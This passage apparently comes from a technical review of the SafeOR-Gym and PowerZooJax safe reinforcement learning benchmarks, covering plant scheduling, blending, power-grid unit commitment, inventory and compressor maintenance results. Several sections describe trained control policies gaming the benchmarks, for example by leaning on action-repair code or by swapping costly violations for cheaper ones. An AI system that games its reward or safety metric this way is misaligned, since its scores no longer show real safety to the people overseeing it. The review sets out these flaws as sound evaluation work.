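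Materials can have the same conflict, since two tasks may each pass the check for 30 tonnes of B but together use 60. L does record a violation in this case, because B is an intermediate. The published experiments probably avoided double-booked equipment, as the plant had three tasks and three pieces of equipment. Anyone writing a data file with shared equipment should test for double-booking first.

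The scaling stage also maps the policy's lowest action to the minimum batch, so if that minimum is above zero, the policy can't choose to leave a task idle. In the example, the policy chose its lowest possible action for the reaction and still incurred a cost of 2. One rule rounds actions within 0.001 of zero to exactly zero, but even if zero means "no batch", the rule covers only a thousandth of the range.

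The repair also doesn't check whether the output tank has room, so a policy that can't idle will keep producing while it has inputs and free equipment, even if its tanks are full. How much this matters depends on the minimum batch sizes in the data file.

### What action repair means for safety

Without action repair, the simulated plant could use material it does not have, which would make the rest of the episode meaningless. Repair also lets the episode continue after an invalid action, so the policy can learn from the remaining hours.

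But the simulated plant never performs the bad action, so the benchmark tests the policy and the repair code together. In a real plant, a request to purify 38 tonnes when the tank holds 30 might run a pump dry, or an interlock (an automatic block on unsafe operations) might stop the whole batch. To reproduce the simulator's behaviour, engineers would have to install the same repair code between the policy and the equipment. That code would also need accurate stock readings. In the simulator it uses the exact stock, but with a level gauge that reads two tonnes too high, it would allow a batch that the tank can't supply.

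A policy may also learn to rely on the repair. In the example, requesting 50 tonnes of purification earns the same reward as requesting 30, because both result in a batch of 30. A policy can therefore get the largest feasible batch by always requesting the maximum. Only λ·R discourages this, and if λ is small, the policy can do it and stay within the budget. Its score would look safe, but without the repair code it would constantly request impossible batches.

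Clipping is harder to justify than repair because it removes the consequences of something that did happen. The simulator deletes the ten surplus tonnes of B, leaving a full tank and a free reactor. In a real plant, the surplus would spill, or it would have to stay in the reactor and delay the next batch. A policy trained in the simulator learns that overfilling a tank has a cost of one and no further effect.

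For future work, Ramanujam and colleagues recommend training methods that enforce hard constraints while choosing an action, instead of correcting it afterwards or relying on soft penalties.

### Results on the scheduling tasks

The published scheduling problem is small, with three raw materials, two intermediates, two products, three tasks and three pieces of equipment. An episode has 30 periods, and the demand is the same in every episode.

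Ramanujam and colleagues also built a state-task network, which describes the plant by its materials and how they move between pieces of equipment. The policy chooses a batch for each pairing of a task with a piece of equipment, so two reactors of different sizes can have different batch limits. The repair and the four-part cost are nearly the same as in the first version. The experiments used the same materials and demand, with one fixed assignment of tasks to equipment. The optimal reward is 363.78 in both versions, so the second set of results adds little independent evidence.

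None of the eight algorithms came near the optimum or met the budget. On the resource-task network, rewards ranged from −48 to −12 and costs from 71 to 84, about three times the budget of 25. Costs on the state-task network had the same range.

A policy can run the plant and fill many orders yet still earn a negative reward. The optimal reward cannot exceed the total value of the orders, so the orders were worth at least 363.78. A policy that sold nothing would have lost one and a half times their value in penalties, for a reward below −545. To score −48 or better on the resource-task network, a policy had to meet at least 55% of the demand by value, although some of the product may have come from the opening stock.

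The costs are whole numbers, which suggests they are mainly counts of violations. Repair would usually add fractions, since a neural network rarely outputs a whole number of tonnes. If the costs are violation counts, a cost of 71 over 30 periods is an average of about 2.4 violations per period. The training graphs for both networks show that violations of stock limits were much more common than violations of equipment rules.

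Four of the algorithms had a cost of exactly 71 on the resource-task network. They may have learned similar behaviour, or 71 may be close to the lowest cost that any policy can reach in this plant. The second explanation would fit the scaling rule, because a policy that can't stop production can't keep its tanks from overflowing. Converting the solver's schedule into actions and running it through the simulator would show which explanation is right. If that schedule also had a cost well above 25, the policies' failure to meet the budget would be due more to the environment than to the algorithms.

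The policies may also have needed more training. Ramanujam and colleagues describe progress on both networks as slow, and each training run took between 7 and 22 minutes on a single graphics processor. Testing each policy for ten episodes added little because the demand never changed, so the results don't show how a policy would handle new orders. That ability is the main reason to want a learned policy here, since a plant whose orders are fixed and known can use the solver's schedule.

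### Blending products to a specification

Refineries and chemical plants also mix liquids to make products that meet a specification, such as a maximum sulphur content. In SafeOR-Gym's blending task, the policy decides how much of each source liquid to buy, how much to pump into, between and out of the mixing tanks (blenders), and how much product to sell. The published problem has two sources, two products, two quality properties, four blenders and six periods.

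The policy must keep every stock and the quality of each product within limits, and a blender may not fill and empty in the same period. Breaking a stock limit adds a fixed cost plus an amount that grows with the excess. Breaking any other rule adds a fixed cost each time.

The user can set the simulator to scale infeasible flow requests down until they fit, cancel them, or leave them unchanged. The published experiments used scaling, but even then the simulator cancels all outflow from a blender that is also being filled.

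None of these options corrects product quality. If a blender's contents are out of specification, the simulator still delivers them to the product tank, and the policy can sell them at full price. The cost rises by a fixed amount, regardless of how far the blend is from the specification or how much is delivered. This part of the cost therefore reflects a violation that occurred in the simulated plant, whereas a repaired request never took effect. The benchmark does not model the blend testing or the ability to stop a delivery that a real plant would need.

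The quality rules also make the problem non-convex, which means that the average of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. Suppose a plant has a clean liquid with 0.5% sulphur and a dirty one with 2.5%, and makes a premium product with at most 1% sulphur and a standard product with at most 3%. One acceptable plan puts the clean liquid in blender 1 for the premium product and the dirty liquid in blender 2 for the standard one. Another swaps the blenders. The average of the two plans puts equal amounts of both liquids in each blender, so both blenders contain 1.5% sulphur, and the premium product, which draws from both, fails its specification. A training method that moves gradually from one acceptable plan towards the other has to pass through unacceptable ones.

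The optimal reward for the published problem is 1,800. Five of the eight policies earned between 0 and 0.04, with costs from 180 to 270. The other three earned 0, 225 and 524, each with a cost above 32,000.

A policy that requested zero for every flow would have done better than the first five policies. The task allows this and deducts no reward for unmet demand, so such a policy would earn zero and, if the opening stocks are within their limits, violate no constraints. The five policies also earned almost zero, but their constraint violations were at least seven times the budget.

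In the training graphs, three of these algorithms quickly eliminated stock violations, but their policies increasingly tried to fill and empty blenders at the same time. When this happens, the simulator cancels the outflow, so the product stays in the blender and there is almost nothing to sell. The cost for this violation is fixed, while the cost for a stock violation grows with its size, so the algorithms may have lowered the total cost by replacing stock violations with blender violations.

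### Why small changes make a plan infeasible

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the slow learning on the scheduling tasks to whole-number decisions, such as which task gets which equipment, combined with links between periods. For blending, they point to the non-convex problem and the resulting "non-smooth feasible action space", where the boundary between possible and impossible actions has sharp edges and corners. They suggest this also caused the large swings in reward and cost during training.

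In the imaginary plant, a tiny change in an action can cancel a whole batch. Suppose the tank holds 50 tonnes of B and no more will arrive for two hours. If the policy purifies 30 tonnes now, 20 remain, just enough for a minimum batch in the next hour. If it purifies 30.1 tonnes, only 19.9 remain and the simulator cancels the next batch. The two actions differ by less than 0.007 on the policy's scale from −1 to 1, but the second plan delivers 19.9 tonnes less product.

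An algorithm that learns by small adjustments gets a slightly better result from almost every increase in the size of the first batch, until one more increase makes the result much worse. The loss also appears an hour later, when the next batch fails, so the algorithm has to identify which earlier action caused it.

This explanation is plausible, but Ramanujam and colleagues offer it as a possibility and did not test it separately. One could test it by training the same algorithms on the same plant with the minimum batch sizes set to zero. This would remove the sudden cancellations, but it would also allow idling, so a lower cost would not by itself show whether the cancellations or the inability to idle had been the obstacle.

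## Scheduling power stations and batteries: SafeOR-Gym and PowerZooJax

Scheduling power stations is much like scheduling batch plants. A large steam station takes hours to start and may have to stay off for hours after it shuts down, so grid operators plan ahead which generators to run in each hour. This problem is known as unit commitment. SafeOR-Gym and PowerZooJax both include it, but they differ in which failures they count as unsafe.

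### Unit commitment

If the generators are already running, the operator only chooses their outputs, which engineers call economic dispatch. According to PowerZooJax's *TSO* page, unit commitment adds on/off decisions, start-up expenses, ramp limits and minimum up and down times. PowerZooJax's *power systems primer* describes the added constraints as "inter-temporal", because a decision in one hour restricts the operator's options in later hours.

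Suppose a grid has a 400 MW steam station, which cannot run below 100 MW, and a 150 MW gas turbine. Demand is 100 MW for four hours at night, and the gas turbine can supply it for £1,000 an hour less than the steam station. Switching the steam station off would save £4,000. But if its minimum down time is eight hours, it cannot restart when demand rises to 350 MW in the morning. The gas turbine supplies 150 MW, and customers go without the other 200 MW for four hours. If the steam station's ramp limit is 50 MW an hour, it then needs another six hours to go from 100 MW to full output. Similarly, a minimum up time is how long a generator must run after starting before it can stop.

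Operators also keep a reserve, which is spare capacity on running generators, so that the failure of one station does not cause a blackout. Finally, each power line has a rating, which is the most power it can carry without overheating. If the steam station's only line to a city is rated at 300 MW, the station's last 100 MW cannot reach the city.

### Five generators on one bus

The simpler of SafeOR-Gym's two versions has five generators and runs for 24 hours. All the generators and customers share one bus (a junction in the network), so line ratings don't matter. Each hour, the policy observes the generators' outputs, their recent on/off history and the demand forecast. It then requests an on/off status and an output for each generator.

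The simulator corrects these requests in two stages. It first keeps a generator on if the policy tries to switch it off before its minimum up time has passed, and keeps it off if the policy tries to restart it too early. It then limits each change in output to the ramp limit. For example, if a generator at 100 MW has a ramp limit of 50 MW an hour and the policy requests 180 MW, the generator goes to 150 MW.

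The cost for the hour is:

**cost = w × (S + R + F)**

S is the number of generators that the policy tried to switch too early. R is the number of megawatts by which its requests exceeded the ramp limits, 30 in this example. F is the number of megawatts by which power flows exceeded the lines' ratings, and it applies only to the version with several buses. The user sets the weight w.

The reward is:

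**reward = −(generation + switching + k₁ × unmet demand + k₂ × reserve shortfall)**

The first two terms are the cost of running the generators and the cost of starting and stopping them. A generator with output p has a running cost of a·p² + b·p + c. k₁ is the price per megawatt of unmet demand, and k₂ is the price per megawatt of missing reserve.

In the single-bus version, the cost therefore counts only requests that the simulator corrected before they took effect. A blackout lowers the reward but adds nothing to the cost. The only penalty for surplus power is the fuel burned to produce it, although on a real grid the surplus would push up the frequency. A policy that keeps all five generators on at a constant output has a cost of zero, even if that output is far from demand.

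The ramp check, at least as printed, is also flawed because it uses the requested output before the simulator applies the on/off status. A generator at 400 MW can drop to zero in one hour without a ramp violation if the policy requests "off" and "400 MW" together. If a generator is off and stays off, the policy still has to request at least its minimum output, which counts as an illegal rise from zero. The formula therefore penalises leaving a generator off, unless the minimum is zero or the software works differently.

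### Results with one bus and with four

The second version spreads five generators over four buses with five lines between them. The policy also sets each bus's voltage angle, and the differences between these angles determine how much power flows through each line. If a flow exceeds the line's rating, the simulator adds the excess to the cost and uses the rated flow to calculate unmet demand.

Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms on both versions, including two not yet described in this report. FOCOPS is a trust-region method with a simpler update than CPO. OnCRPO raises the reward when the policy is within its cost budget and lowers the cost when it is over.

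| Algorithm | Reward, one bus | Cost, one bus | Reward, four buses | Cost, four buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −218,334 | 9.19 | −553,465 | 4.21 |
| FOCOPS | −220,312 | 0 | −589,754 | 0 |
| SAC with a PID-adjusted weight | −221,922 | 41.68 | −390,289 | 153.06 |
| CPO | −236,553 | 5.56 | −319,469 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | −236,989 | 8.55 | −313,897 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −298,228 | 153.06 | −414,884 | 195.9 |
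| DDPG-Lagrangian | −337,153 | 108 | −575,239 | 216 |
| P3O | −556,101 | 0 | −1,035,242 | 0 |

With one bus, the solver's optimal reward is −197,258. TRPO-Lagrangian's total expense was 11% above the optimum and FOCOPS's was 12% above, and both algorithms met the cost budget of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a policy meets the budget and its reward is within 35% of the optimum. CPO and OnCRPO also met this standard. These results are far better than those on the batch-scheduling tasks, where no algorithm met the budget.

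P3O also scored zero for constraint violations, but its expense was 2.8 times the optimum. The extra 359,000 could have come from unmet demand, missing reserve or fuel for surplus power, and the published reward doesn't separate them.

The four-bus results show the same problem. Four algorithms had a safety cost of zero, but their expenses ranged from about 314,000 to more than a million. The ranking also changed, with FOCOPS dropping from the second-best reward on one bus to the second-worst on four, and OnCRPO rising from fifth place to first. A good result on a single bus is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can handle a network. Neither version tests how algorithms handle unfamiliar demand, because the published experiments were deterministic.

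### Batteries and a disconnected line

SafeOR-Gym's battery task has three buses, each with a generator and a battery, and three lines rated at 80, 120 and 90 MW. The 120 MW line is switched off because of wildfire risk, since a damaged live line can start a fire. This removes about 41% of the network's total line capacity.

Each hour, the policy sets the generators' outputs, the charging and discharging rates of the batteries, the voltage angles and the amount of load to shed (customers to disconnect deliberately). The energy E in each battery changes as follows:

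**next E = γ × E + η × charge − discharge / η**

Here γ is the fraction of stored energy that carries over to the next hour, and η is the charging and discharging efficiency. Both were 1 in the experiment, so the batteries lost no energy. The policy could charge and discharge the same battery at the same time without wasting any.

If a bus is still short of power, the simulator adds imaginary "slack" generation to fill the gap. The reward decreases with fuel use, shed load and slack generation. The cost covers actions and measurements outside their limits, and any mismatch between the power at each bus and the flows that the voltage angles imply. Slack generation adds to the cost only above a set maximum.

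Six of the eight algorithms had a cost of 0.05 or less, with rewards from −68,691 (SAC-Lagrangian) to −126,974 (FOCOPS). DDPG-Lagrangian had a cost of 120,440. As with unit commitment, disconnecting customers affects the reward but not the cost.

The case also disconnects lines on a schedule fixed in advance, so a policy can learn from the first episode to operate without the 120 MW line. The case doesn't test how a policy would respond if a line failed unexpectedly in the middle of the day.

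### Unmet demand as a cost in expansion planning

SafeOR-Gym treats unmet demand differently in its expansion-planning task, where the policy decides which generators and power lines to build. The published problem covers five regions over ten planning periods, with two types of generator and a possible line between every pair of regions. In each period, the policy chooses how many generators to add in each region and how much power to send between regions. The simulator builds a line the first time the policy sends power through it.

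The reward is the negative of the construction expense. The cost increases when the policy's choice of generators exceeds a region's limit, or when a region's demand exceeds its supply. A shortage of x adds λ₀ + λ₂·x² to the cost, so one large shortage can add more than several small ones with the same total.

CPO and OnCRPO met all demand, with rewards of −313 and −298. DDPG-Lagrangian had a reward of −19 and a constraint cost of 689,140. It spent about a sixteenth as much as OnCRPO, so it must have built very little and left the regions short of power. This failure shows up in the constraint cost, unlike the one in the unit-commitment task.

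### Fifty-four generators in PowerZooJax

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a unit commitment task on a larger standard test grid, with 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 generators. An episode is one day in half-hour steps, and demand follows records from Great Britain, minus wind and solar output. The policy observes 410 numbers, including a two-hour demand forecast. It outputs an on/off request and a preferred power level for each generator, 108 numbers in total.

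The policy sets the outputs only indirectly. The simulator overrides any on/off request that would break a minimum up or down time. It then runs an optimisation called DC optimal power flow, which looks for the cheapest outputs that meet demand within the ramp limits and line ratings. ("DC" refers to a simplified, linear model of the flows.) The policy's preferred outputs shift the prices in this calculation, so the solver follows them only if it can do so within the limits. As with action repair, the scores therefore depend on both the policy and the solver.

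The reward is the negative of the total cost of fuel, start-ups and keeping generators running. Two safety violations are measured separately, both in megawatts. One is how far the power on the lines exceeds their ratings, and the other is how far spare capacity falls below 5% of demand. Each has its own threshold of zero, so a policy passes only if neither violation occurs in any half-hour.

The whole simulation runs on a graphics processor. Training for 20 million steps, or about 1,140 years of grid operation, took less than nine minutes, compared with about three hours when the simulator ran on an ordinary processor. In a separate speed test, it simulated about 1,100 days of operation per second. At that speed, testing a policy on the 300 days needed to show that violations affect fewer than 1% of days would take under a second. However, weather and demand records would limit the number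 of distinct days available.

### Expense, violations and stress tests

Pan and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with two simple rules. PPO received no penalty for violations, while PPO-Lagrangian penalized each type of violation with an adjustable weight. The "merit order" rule switches on the cheapest generators first until their capacity covers demand plus 5%, and ignores line ratings. The "all on" rule keeps every generator running. The researchers trained each algorithm five times and tested each resulting policy on 50 days.

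The table shows the expense and the share of half-hours with a violation. The last two columns show results from stress tests, in which the researchers cut the line ratings to 85% or raised demand by 15%.

| Controller | Expense per day | Reserve shortfall | Line overload | Overload, lower ratings | Overload, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
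| Merit order | £2.89 million | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | £4.34 million | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

PPO was the cheapest controller and the least safe. During training, its cost fell while both kinds of violation became more common, as expected when the reward does not include safety. PPO-Lagrangian eliminated reserve shortfalls, including in both stress tests, and had far fewer overloads, but it cost more than twice as much as PPO.

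No controller met the zero threshold for overloads. With some combinations of generators switched on, there may be no solution that stays within every rating. The solver also stops after 200 rounds of calculation, so it may return a slightly infeasible answer. Even with every generator on, 3.5% of half-hours had an overload. Pan and colleagues give no oracle result for this task, so it's unclear whether any controller could have reached zero.

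The overload rate also understates how much PPO-Lagrangian improved safety. Its rate was a sixth of PPO's, but its total overload, summed over lines and half-hours, was about 140 times smaller, averaging 1.8 MW per day compared with 248 MW. The average per half-hour with an overload was about 15 MW for PPO and 0.6 MW for PPO-Lagrangian. Overloads this small would also fit the explanation that the solver sometimes stops too early.

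The stress tests show that some of the improvement depends on conditions. With lower line ratings, PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rose 2.6-fold, while the "all on" rule's rose about 1.5-fold. PPO-Lagrangian was still much safer than merit order, but cost 21% more. Conditions also change somewhat in the ordinary test, because the training data run from April to December 2025 and the test data from January to March 2026.

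The absence of reserve shortfalls is encouraging, but each policy was tested on only 50 days. If those days were independent, a policy with no shortfalls in testing could still have one on up to about 6% of days, at 95% confidence.

### What counts towards the cost

The two unit-commitment tasks share most of their rules but score violations differently.

| Event | SafeOR-Gym | PowerZooJax |
|---|---|---|
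| Switching a generator too early | Repaired, adds to cost | Overridden, no cost |
| Requesting too fast a change in output | Repaired, adds to cost | Solver keeps within limit, no cost |
| Line overload | Adds to cost (four-bus version) | Separate cost |
| Reserve shortfall | Lowers reward | Separate cost |
| Unmet demand | Lowers reward | No separate term |

SafeOR-Gym's cost mostly measures whether the policy chooses actions that the generators cannot carry out. PowerZooJax's costs measure the state of the grid after the simulator has corrected the actions. A policy could therefore choose impossible actions all day and still count as safe in PowerZooJax, as could one that runs without reserve all day in SafeOR-Gym.

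The difference can change which policy passes. Suppose a lean policy runs few generators and an ample policy runs more. Over a day, their results are:

| | Lean policy | Ample policy |
|---|---|---|
| Running expense | £200,000 | £215,000 |
| Requests above ramp limits | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| Reserve shortfall, summed over the day | 60 MW | 0 MW |
| **Reserve in the reward, at £100 per MW** | reward −206,000, cost 0 | reward −215,000, cost 10 |
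| **Reserve in the cost** | reward −200,000, cost 60 | reward −215,000, cost 10 |

When missing reserve is penalised in the reward, both policies meet a cost budget of 25, and the lean policy has the higher reward and the lower cost. Only the ample policy is safe if missing reserve counts towards the cost instead, even though the generators behave identically in both cases. If the penalty stays in the reward, raising the price of missing reserve above £250 per MW would give the ample policy the higher reward, but the lean policy would still count as safe.

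Putting a price on reserve can be reasonable. A shortfall harms nobody unless a generator fails or demand jumps, and a brief, small one may be worth accepting if the alternative is to start another power station. Conventional optimisation models also mix prices and constraints. LTB's *DCUC*, a documentation page for power-system modelling software, describes a model that makes reserve a constraint but puts a price on unserved load. This works when the operator knows the right prices and looks at the whole result. It suits a benchmark less well if policies are labelled safe by cost alone, because the label then leaves out the failures that matter most to customers.

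PowerZooJax has no term for unmet demand in its reward or its costs. If the running generators cannot meet demand, the result is recorded as a large reserve shortfall. But the published shortfall rate counts only the half-hours with a shortfall, so being one megawatt below the 5% margin counts the same as a blackout.

### How a total can hide a violation

SafeOR-Gym adds all its violations into a single cost. In the four-bus task, they have equal weight, so switching one generator too early counts as much as one megawatt of overload. As in the batch plant, this balance shifts if the user changes the units in the data file.

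Suppose the weight is 1 and a policy's requests exceed the ramp limits by 30 MW, with no line overloads. Its cost is 30, above the budget of 25. After more training, the excess requests fall to 5 MW, but the lines are overloaded by 15 MW. The cost is now 20, so the policy counts as safe. Yet the simulator would have corrected the ramp requests anyway, while the overload would have heated a real line. If overloads had a separate limit of zero, only the first policy would meet it.

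Ramanujam and colleagues plot each type of violation during training, and the plots show, for example, that the SAC-based methods kept breaking ramp limits. But their evaluation results give only the total, so readers cannot tell which types of violation the trained policies still commit.

Adding violations together hides nothing if the budget is zero, because any violation exceeds the budget. It becomes a problem when the budget is positive or when researchers rank policies that have all failed. Separate costs are more informative in both cases, but each kind of violation then needs its own threshold. Even a separate cost can be too broad. For example, PowerZooJax sums overloads across 186 lines, so its overload cost cannot distinguish one badly overloaded line from many slightly overloaded ones.

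### PowerZooJax's four other tasks

The other tasks cover an electricity market, two local distribution networks and a data centre. The market task is more about market power than safety. Five generation companies submit price offers, and each company's reward is its profit. The task records line overloads but does not use them to constrain the companies. Policies trained with a multi-agent version of PPO earned £395,000 a day in total, compared with £6,900 for offers at the true cost of generation and £598,000 for the highest allowed offers.

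In the first distribution task, the policy reduces or delays the demand of six flexible customers on a 33-bus network. The reward is the negative of the energy lost in the wires, and the cost is the number of buses with a voltage more than 6% above or below its nominal value. PPO lowered daily losses from 2.89 to 1.94 MWh and nearly eliminated voltage violations by cutting about 17 MWh of customers' demand each day and delaying another 11 MWh. Neither the reward nor the cost penalizes cutting demand, so a policy can score very well on both efficiency and safety even if it cuts 17 MWh of demand to reduce losses by less than 1 MWh.

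PPO had no constraint on voltage in this task, yet it averaged 0.0003 violations per half-hour, compared with 0.017 for PPO-Lagrangian. These results suggest that lower losses and safe voltages mostly went together, although Pan and colleagues describe them as conflicting goals. Lower demand means less current, which reduces both the losses and the voltage drop along the wires. Pan and colleagues attribute PPO-Lagrangian's weaker result to violations becoming too rare to provide much signal for adjusting its weight.

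The second distribution task has twelve devices on a 141-bus network: four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Each device has its own controller, which sees only nearby voltages and a brief summary of the rest of the network. The task measures voltage violations, overloaded lines and device problems separately. Under ordinary conditions, leaving every device idle caused no voltage violations, so the test could not distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. When the researchers narrowed the permitted voltage range from 6% to 4% either side of nominal, idle devices led to violations in 8.7 of the 48 half-hours. The best trained controllers reduced this to 4.9, while the Lagrangian version reduced it only to 7.9.

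The data-centre task models a small local grid with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a connection to the main grid. Every five minutes for a day, the policy decides how many AI training and fine-tuning jobs to start, how much to cool the servers, and how to use the battery and the diesel generator. The workload comes from Google's records. The reward combines energy use, expense and carbon emissions, and the three costs are for jobs that miss their deadlines, overheated servers and power shortages. The simulator returns these costs separately, but Pan and colleagues trained the policies with fixed penalties in the reward.

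SAC earned a return of −2,595, compared with −6,011 for a rule that uses solar power first, then the battery, then diesel. No servers overheated and no power shortages occurred under any controller, and missed deadlines were extremely rare, even under a rule that did no scheduling. As in the second distribution task, ordinary days were too easy to test safety. PowerZooJax defines stress tests for the data centre with hotter conditions, less solar power, different workloads and a weaker diesel generator, but the published results cover only ordinary days. None of the stress tests includes a loss of the main grid connection, when the data centre would depend most on its battery and diesel generator.

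## Managing inventory and compressor maintenance: SafeOR-Gym

SafeOR-Gym's inventory task is a poor test of safety because almost any controller stays within the limits, as was true of two PowerZooJax tasks on ordinary days. Its air-separation production task is also a poor test, because every algorithm far exceeded the budget. A third task, servicing the compressors of an air-separation plant, is between these two in difficulty and distinguishes safe policies from unsafe ones much better.

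### A supply chain with eleven routes

In the inventory task, two suppliers sell raw material to three producers, which supply two distributors. The distributors supply one retailer, which serves one market. Eleven routes connect them, and goods take one day to travel along each. Every day for 30 days, the policy, as central planner, sets the order size on each route. Ramanujam and colleagues based the task on a single-product model that Hector Perez and colleagues published in 2021.

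The reward is sales revenue minus the expense of buying, producing, storing and moving goods, and minus a charge for backlog (demand the retailer has not yet met). The cost, which measures constraint violations, covers orders above a route's capacity, stocks or goods in transit outside their limits, and backlog above a set maximum. A late delivery therefore lowers the reward but counts as a violation only if the backlog exceeds that maximum. As a general rule in the suite, Ramanujam and colleagues put delays in the reward and reserve the cost for hard limits, such as the rule that stock cannot be negative.

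An oversized order is a violation on the day the policy places it, but a shortage takes longer to appear. Suppose nobody holds spare stock and the planner stops buying raw material on Monday. The producers have nothing to ship on Tuesday, the distributors have nothing on Wednesday, and the retailer runs out on Thursday. If the planner resumes buying on Thursday, the new goods reach the retailer on Sunday. Spare stock along the chain would postpone the shortage, which helps customers but makes it harder for an algorithm to connect the backlog with Monday's decision.

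### Eight costs of zero

All eight algorithms had a cost of exactly zero in testing. Their rewards differed by almost 22,000.

| Controller | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (optimisation solver) | 11,266 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | 7,599 | 0 |
| CPO | 7,303 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7,198 | 0 |
| SAC with a PID-adjusted weight | 5,556 | 0 |
| P3O | 1,499 | 0 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −4,858 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | −6,434 | 0 |
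| SAC-Lagrangian | −14,387 | 0 |

All the algorithms performed the same on the limits, so the task tested profit rather than safety. Only OnCRPO came within 35% of the optimal profit, the suite's standard for a solved task. CPO missed that standard by less than a percentage point.

The limits had some effect early in training, when policies placed orders that were too large, but all eight algorithms learned to avoid such orders. Violations of the limits on stock, goods in transit, sales and backlog were close to zero for every algorithm. Lead times would make these violations hard to avoid, so the published case hardly tests lead times, the feature that makes supply chains difficult.

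SAC-Lagrangian's result shows how loose the limits were. It lost 14,387 in a month, probably by leaving many customers unserved or buying far more than it sold, yet its backlog and stocks stayed within bounds. The loss is weak evidence against Lagrangian methods. When constraint violations are below the allowed level, the weight on them falls towards zero and SAC-Lagrangian becomes ordinary SAC, so the loss probably came from the underlying algorithm. SAC-Lagrangian also took the longest to train, about three hours compared with 50 minutes for OnCRPO.

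Demand was probably the same in every inventory test episode, so running ten of them probably added little information, as in the batch plant. The environment can draw daily demand at random, but the published inventory scores don't vary between episodes, while some scores for the maintenance task, which has random breakdowns, do.

### Ordering rules and OR-Gym

Ramanujam and colleagues also tested two classical ordering rules that need no training. Both use the inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus the goods on order minus the backlog. Under an (s, S) rule, a warehouse whose position falls to s or below orders enough to raise it to S. With s = 20 and S = 100, a warehouse at 15 orders 85 units. Under an (r, Q) rule, the warehouse orders a fixed quantity Q whenever its position falls to r or below. With r = 20 and Q = 60, the same warehouse orders 60 units.

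The (s, S) rule earned 7,610, about the same as OnCRPO. The (r, Q) rule earned 10,949, 44% more than OnCRPO and within 3% of the optimum. The solver that computed the optimum was given all the demand in advance, so a rule that uses no forecast could hardly have done better.

Ramanujam and colleagues report the rules' rewards but not their constraint violations, so the (r, Q) rule may have broken limits that the learned policies respected. They also do not explain how they chose S and Q. If they tuned these values on the same 30 days of demand, the rule might do worse in another month. But the learned policies also trained on this supply chain, and none came close to the rule's reward.

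Ramanujam and colleagues criticise OR-Gym because simple rules often solve its problems, and write that such rules typically break the constraints in SafeOR-Gym. The inventory result weakens this argument for the suite, because a simple rule came closer to the optimum than any of the eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, although the rule's constraint violations are unknown.

OR-Gym, which Christian Hubbs, Perez and colleagues described in 2020, already included supply chain problems. According to the project page, *or gym*, its developers wanted to introduce operations researchers to reinforcement learning through classic problems that traditional methods can also solve.

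OR-Gym and SafeOR-Gym treat impossible orders differently. A tutorial on the AI site TOPBOTS gives the example of a buyer who orders 150 units from a supplier that can ship 100 and has only 90 in stock. In OR-Gym, the supplier sends 90 units and the episode continues, so a policy can order far too much every day without any effect on its score. SafeOR-Gym adds a cost when an order exceeds the route's capacity. This improves measurement, but it made no difference to the final scores because all eight costs were zero.

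### Three compressors and their service deadlines

An air-separation plant compresses and cools air to split it into nitrogen, oxygen and other gases. In the maintenance task, three compressors must meet the combined demand for nitrogen and oxygen gas for 31 days. Each day, the policy chooses which compressors to service, how hard to run the others and how much gas to buy from outside at a high price. It receives an exact 30-day forecast of demand and electricity prices. The reward is the negative of the total cost of electricity and purchased gas.

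Each compressor has a deadline, which is the number of days it can run before it needs a service. A service takes a fixed number of days, and a minimum time must pass before the next one. The simulator calculates the cost from the policy's requests and then corrects them. Each violation has its own weight, w:

| Violation | Printed cost | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a service with n days left | w × eⁿ | The service continues |
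| Missing the service deadline | w on the deadline day, then w × days overdue | The service starts |
| Servicing too soon after the last service | −w × days since the last service | The service is cancelled |
| Running a compressor during its service | w × requested output | The output becomes zero |
| Producing more or less than demand | w × the difference | None |

The exponential gives interruptions a high cost. If w is 1 and a policy starts a four-day service but doesn't select maintenance on the remaining three days, the cost is e³ + e² + e, or about 30, which exceeds the budget of 25. The simulator still completes the service on schedule, so the compressor is not harmed.

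The cost of missing a maintenance deadline is supposed to grow with each day of delay, but under the printed rules it almost never does, because the simulator forces maintenance on the deadline day and resets the compressor's clock. A compressor can be overdue only if it starts the episode overdue. Forced maintenance also takes no longer than planned maintenance, whereas a real breakdown might damage the compressor and put it out of action for weeks.

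The minus sign in the third row looks like an error. With a positive weight, a policy that requests a service ten days after the last one lowers its total cost by 10w, and this reduction could offset the cost of a real violation. A negative weight would make the cost positive, but the request closest to being allowed would then have the largest cost. The formula may be missing a constant. For example, w × (minimum gap − days since the last service) would be positive for a request made too early and would fall as the days since the last service increased.

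The demand formula also doesn't match its description. Ramanujam and colleagues say that supply includes purchased gas, but the printed formula counts only the plant's own production. If the software follows the formula, buying gas adds to the expense without reducing the constraint cost, so a policy can't use purchases to make up for a compressor under maintenance. The software may well differ from the paper on both points, so users should check the signs and terms in the code before interpreting a constraint cost.

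### Saving expense by breaking the rules

Ramanujam and colleagues added random breakdowns to the second of the task's two versions. At the start of each episode, the simulator sets each compressor's deadline to the usual day, one day earlier or two days earlier, with equal probability.

| Algorithm | Reward, fixed deadlines | Cost, fixed deadlines | Reward, random breakdowns | Cost, random breakdowns |
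|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 19.85 | −1,217 | 21.35 |
| OnCRPO | −1,277 | 25.56 | −1,244 | 103.21 |
| CPO | −1,284 | 29.59 | −1,240 | 7.88 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | −1,188 | 962 |
| P3O | −1,188 | 752 | −1,179 | 939 |
| SAC with a PID-adjusted weight | −274 | 11,461 | −524 | 8,600 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −274 | 11,461 | −274 | 11,521 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −1,701 | 11,676 | −1,701 | 11,676 |

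(The paper prints FOCOPS's reward with random breakdowns as +1,188, but the reward cannot be positive here.)

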